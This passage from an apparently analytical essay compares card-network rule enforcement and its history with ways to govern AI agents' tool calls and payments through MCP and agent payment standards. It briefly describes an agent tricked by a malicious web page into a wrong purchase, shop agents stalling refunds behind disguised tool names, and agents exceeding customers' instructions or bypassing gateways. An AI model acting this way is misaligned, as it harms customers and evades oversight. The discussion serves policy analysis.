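The sample would have to include proposals that never found a sponsor, because many proposals probably fail at that stage. Even then, it would miss proposals that people never wrote because they expected a refusal. A regulator or consumer group could test the process directly by submitting the receipt proposal with a working prototype and seeing where it stopped.

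Researchers could test whether concentrated control helps by measuring how long after a security flaw in MCP is disclosed the fix reaches the software most people use. They could compare this with the time for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software. Kubernetes contributors elect its steering committee. If MCP fixes were consistently faster, including those that cost its leading companies money, the case for control by a small group would be much stronger.

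## What card networks did with a similar position

Visa and Mastercard can make shops follow their rules, although few shops have a contract with either company. MCP's maintainers can write rules but don't have this power. Both card networks have used it to fight fraud and impose security rules, and also against businesses that no court had found to be breaking the law.

### How a payment and its rules reach the shop

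Suppose the customer bought the 400-dollar coffee machine with a Visa card. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe five parties to such a payment: the customer, the issuing bank that supplied the card, the network, the acquiring bank that holds the shop's merchant account, and the shop. A processor such as Stripe often stands between the shop and the acquiring bank. The payment goes as follows:

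1. The shop sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank.
2. The acquiring bank uses the network to ask the issuing bank for authorization.
3. The issuing bank considers details such as the customer's balance, the country and a category code for what the shop sells. It then approves or refuses.
4. The answer returns to the shop by the same route.
5. Later, often within a day, the money moves from the issuing bank to the acquiring bank.

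Card networks apply their rules to merchants through a chain of contracts. The network licenses the banks, and Visa's rulebook (2024) covers both acquiring banks' duties and their agreements with merchants. If a merchant breaks a rule, the network can fine the acquiring bank, which can recover the money from the merchant.

The acquiring bank also has its own reason to be careful, because it has to cover the loss if a customer reverses a payment and the shop has disappeared. Banks therefore check shops before accepting them, and often hold back 10 percent of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months.

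This kind of reversal, called a chargeback, gives the customer a remedy if the shop's agent stalls the refund. The customer tells the issuing bank that the machine arrived broken, usually within about 120 days, and the bank can take the money back. The bank thus learns about a missing refund even though the tool calls contain no record of one. A shop with too many chargebacks also risks losing its account. McCoy and colleagues cite a study of fake antivirus sellers who managed their refunds to keep monthly chargebacks just below the level that triggers scrutiny.

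### Three banks behind most of the spam

In 2010, most efforts against spam filtered the emails or took down the websites. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and identified 45 sales programmes for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76, and the card issuer's records showed which acquiring bank had handled each one.

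Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. A spammer who lost a web domain could buy another for under a dollar, but opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept a spammer as a customer. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four more months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared.

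The 95 percent figure weights each programme by how much spam advertised it, which may differ from how much it sold. It also assumes that a programme always used the banks seen in the test purchases, though repeat orders mostly supported this.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that US issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to the acquiring banks identified in their study. A few test purchases could update the list of banks faster than a seller could open a new account. US issuers had already done something similar with online gambling.

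### What happened when brand owners complained

Brand owners soon tried something similar through the networks' complaint process. A brand owner buys a counterfeit, and the network identifies the seller's acquiring bank and warns it. The bank can contest the complaint after investigating it, but otherwise must stop such sales or face escalating fines (Krebs on Security, 2012).

McCoy and colleagues measured the results. Over about two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes selling medicines or software, and 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. McCoy and colleagues then checked where the programme's next order went:

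| Next order after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Most sellers moved to another bank. The share that stopped was hardly higher after a complaint than without one, and among pharmacies it was lower, at 4 of 32 accounts. But moving was expensive, because the old bank could keep the money it had held back, sometimes more than a million dollars.

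The software sellers did worse. Of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, 6 were followed by no further successful order. One brand owner, identified as Microsoft in a talk by Savage (2013), complained about every programme and then pursued each one to its next bank. Two programmes kept their accounts by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell other companies', so a participant on a Russian-language forum overstated the effect in writing that all the software programmes had closed. A Latvian bank that several programmes used also collapsed that month, so the complaints may not explain all of the disruption. Still, the sellers' own messages are good evidence that the campaign hurt them, and that it did so because the brand owner persisted.

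The surviving sellers adapted by disguising their sales. In 2010, close to 90 percent of the pharmacy purchases carried the correct category code. Then Visa classified the pharmacy codes as high-risk, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Naming a refund tool `lookup_order` is the same trick, but no one enforces a rule against it, whereas a false category code can bring a large fine.

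Sellers also tried to recognise test buyers. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of a driving licence, which drove away real customers too. One affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. McCoy (2016) later described dishonest payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected testers. A regulator posing as a customer to test a shop's refund agent could expect similar countermeasures.

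Few customers followed the sellers to other ways of paying. McCoy and colleagues report that software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examines the leaked database of a website that sold attacks on other websites. After investigators disrupted its PayPal payments, the site switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch with it.

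The card network was a strong chokepoint partly because customers didn't want to learn a new way to pay. Agents may be less reluctant, since an agent that already has a cryptocurrency wallet can use it as easily as a card. The evidence from card networks therefore probably overstates how well payment controls would work on agents.

### The data security standard as private auditing

Card networks also require shops to protect card numbers. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB issued a joint standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), in December 2004. Two years later they founded a council to maintain it. The council writes the standard's twelve requirements, which cover matters such as encryption and logging, and approves the assessors. The networks and acquiring banks enforce the standard.

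A shop with more than six million Visa payments a year needs a full assessment every year, usually from an outside assessor that it chooses and pays. Most smaller shops assess themselves with a questionnaire. Self-assessment makes covering millions of shops affordable, but the networks learn little from a small shop that answers dishonestly.

Industry guides commonly put the fines for non-compliance at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and the charges after a breach can be much larger. After intruders stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa took more than $13 million from Genesco's acquiring banks, which recovered the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties.

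Even with these penalties, many companies fall out of compliance. Verizon, which sells assessments, found that 55.4 percent of the organisations it examined in 2016 met every requirement, but only 27.9 percent did in 2019. Many of these organisations had passed before and were having an interim check. The measure is strict, since one lapse counts as a failure, but the results suggest that passing an annual assessment is weak evidence of compliance in the months that follow.

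Some companies were breached soon after passing the card networks' security assessments. The payment processor Heartland passed in April 2008, and intruders collected data from up to 130 million cards on its network that year. The retailer Target passed in September 2013 and lost about 40 million card numbers that November and December.

After the Heartland breach, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had turned out to be compliant when it was breached. That defence is hard to disprove, because an investigator will nearly always find, after a theft, some requirement the company had missed. A more informative test would use assessments made before any breach and compare how often companies that passed and companies that failed later lost data.

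A similar system for agents would have the same weak points, and its yearly certificates would probably go out of date faster, because a shop can change its agent's model, instructions or tools in an afternoon.

### Cutting off lawful businesses

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it. Senator Joe Lieberman had publicly urged companies to stop serving the site, but no court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. PayPal and Mastercard cited their rules against facilitating illegal activity, and Visa said it was investigating whether WikiLeaks had broken its rules.

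WikiLeaks said the following year that the blockade had cost it 95 percent of its revenue. DataCell, which collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Valitor, the Icelandic company that processed its card payments. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to restore the service. The network's decision had reached DataCell through a chain of contracts, and those contracts also gave DataCell a company it could sue.

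In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment companies to find those that knowingly took money from customers' accounts for fraudulent merchants. Like the spam researchers, officials reasoned that a fraudster without a bank couldn't collect money. Most of the cases concerned direct withdrawals from bank accounts, not card payments.

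Critics, including many Republicans in Congress, accused the Justice Department of pressing banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders. They pointed to a list of high-risk merchants from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, that included ammunition sellers and pornography alongside Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but concluded that the list had created that impression. The department ended the operation in 2017.

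In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving Steam and itch.io, two online game shops, because they sold games depicting rape and incest. Within days Steam's owner, Valve, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors or of card networks and banks, and removed many adult games. itch.io hid all its adult content from its search pages, including games nobody had complained about.

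Mastercard replied that it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve answered that Mastercard had declined to talk to it directly, and that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against payments that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole judgment, may damage its reputation. Both accounts could be true, because lawful games can disappear if each company in the chain interprets a vague rule cautiously, even if nobody at the network decided to remove them.

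The networks have legal as well as reputational reasons for caution. In 2022 a US judge allowed a woman to pursue a claim against Visa for processing payments for the owner of Pornhub, which had hosted a sexual video of her as a child. Critics accept that networks should stop payments for illegal material, but object to private companies deciding which lawful material people can sell. Developers whose games Steam removed had no contract with Mastercard and no obvious way to appeal to it.

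The US government has since moved against account closures. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. That December a bank regulator reported in preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries, including oil, guns and tobacco, between 2020 and 2023. Banks had long blamed many closures on the government's rules against money laundering. The order applies to banks and their regulators and doesn't abolish the card networks' own rules on reputation.

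Any rule that let an MCP gateway refuse "harmful" calls could spread the way Mastercard's rule did. A narrower rule, such as one against refunding more than the customer paid, would require less guesswork.

### What MCP would need to work the same way

The networks' power depends on features that MCP mostly lacks:

| | Card networks | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Networks license banks, and banks accept or reject shops | Anyone can write a client or a server |
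| Contracts | Network to bank to shop, often with a processor in between | An open-source licence, with no duties toward outsiders |
| Fees | A share of each sale: in 2012, under 2 percent for a low-risk shop and 10 percent or more for a risky one | None |
| Penalties | Fines, withheld money, loss of the account | Removal from a registry, or a lower ranking for an official software kit |
| Identity checks | The bank checks the shop before its first payment | A client name that nobody verifies, with a sign-in if the server requires one |
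| Other routes | Cash, bank transfers and cryptocurrency, which cost an online shop many customers | Browsers, scripts and direct requests, which often work just as well |

The last row probably matters most. McCoy and colleagues cite a large online pharmacy that received over 95 percent of its revenue through card networks. A shop expelled from Visa therefore loses sales, but an agent refused by an MCP gateway may be able to use a browser instead.

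In card networks, membership and fees also reinforce each other. A bank vets shops because it is liable for them, and it can afford to because it earns a fee on each sale. Nobody earns a fee from an MCP call or becomes liable for approving the server that receives it.

Large hosts are the closest equivalent to an acquiring bank. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could require every tool server in its directory to keep records, and remove any that didn't. Getting hosts to do this would be easier for a regulator than persuading MCP's maintainers to change the protocol, but it would cover only agents that run in those hosts and use their directories. It would also give each host the kind of discretion over tool servers that Mastercard has over games.

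### Agents under card rules

Card rules already cover payments an agent makes with a card, but they divide payments into ones the customer makes and ones a shop makes later under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a coffee machine when the price falls below 400 dollars. Two weeks later the agent finds one at a shop the customer has never visited. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that such a purchase fits neither category, because the customer isn't present and has no earlier agreement with the shop.

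An agent's purchase can also fail a security check. Online card payments often use a system called 3-D Secure, which examines up to 150 details, such as the customer's device and location. An agent working from a data centre looks suspicious, so the issuing bank may send a code to the customer's phone. The purchase fails if the agent can't get the code.

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for purchases by agents. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's core rules have expressly covered these purchases since April 2026, and that they require identity verification under Visa's own specifications and a token, a substitute card number issued for the purpose. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April. According to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells web agents,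 Visa also requires defined payment instructions, an acknowledgment that the cardholder is responsible, and order confirmations kept for 120 days. Visa could thus use contracts to require a record similar to the one a regulator would struggle to get into MCP.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check whether Visa recognises an agent, which customer the agent is acting for, and whether the payment details belong to the purchase. In June, Visa (2026) announced a registry of agents and a system for scoring them. A product that Visa (2026) released as a pilot in April connects shops and agent developers to several networks and protocols at once. If many shops adopt it, Visa will operate their gateway to its competitors' systems as well as its own.

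Mastercard has a programme called Agent Pay and its own tokens for agents, but FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public rules didn't mention agents as of April. When an agent makes a Mastercard purchase, the banks have to apply rules that weren't written for agents.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the customer wanted. The customer first signs an Intent Mandate, such as "a coffee machine for under 400 dollars". A second signed record, the Cart Mandate, covers the particular machine, shop and price. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into buying a television, the purchase won't match the mandates. According to Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, a version Google released in April 2026 also supports purchases with nobody present, based on instructions the customer approved beforehand.

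The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards, now hosts that work. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group turning both frameworks into common specifications, so the companies that enforce the rules will also have a large say in the format of the evidence.

In August, Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other companies also formed a group to standardise authorization and risk management for agents (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). In September the two networks began work with the payment company Ant International on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. The framework would let one network recognise an agent that another trusts, while each keeps its own approval process (The Straits Times, 2026, *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and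 Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*). The companies are working through a platform that Singapore's central bank convened, so a public authority is at least involved.

There may not be much activity to oversee yet. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that people were adopting AI for shopping, but paying through agents lagged behind, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that by late October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, though the number of partners doesn't show how many purchases agents made.

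The rules are also unclear about mistakes, such as an agent buying the wrong coffee machine. FBT Gibbons explains that US rules on electronic transfers protect customers mainly against payments they didn't authorise, and a customer who gave the agent access may count as having authorised the mistaken purchase. Worldpay, a large payment processor, also says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that nobody has settled who pays. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has updated its terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money.

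When a customer disputes a purchase made by an AI agent, the bank often can't tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a November conference at which speakers considered how a bank that can see an agent's spending could verify what the customer had delegated. A signed mandate could settle that, but TinyFish found that the card networks' public dispute guides neither provide for one nor include a separate code for disputes about agents. Until the networks add such a code, they can't easily count how often agents exceed their instructions.

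Moving control from the tool call to the payment would let the issuing bank refuse an agent's card purchase even if the agent bypassed MCP. But if the agent types an ordinary card number into a checkout page, the payment carries no token identifying the agent. Payment controls also wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a customer list or deleting a database, since neither involves a payment.

Agents can also pay without a card. In x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a server responds to an agent's request with a price and the web's "Payment Required" code. The agent sends a signed payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency, and receives what it asked for. Card rules don't apply, and the customer has no right to a chargeback. Many of the payment tools Stein counted use cryptocurrency, so agents can already pay without cards.

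Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, and the GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to do so. But FBT Gibbons notes that issuers usually act only on a request from a court or the police. Freezing may help stop a large theft, but it won't get a customer a 400-dollar refund for a coffee machine that arrived broken.
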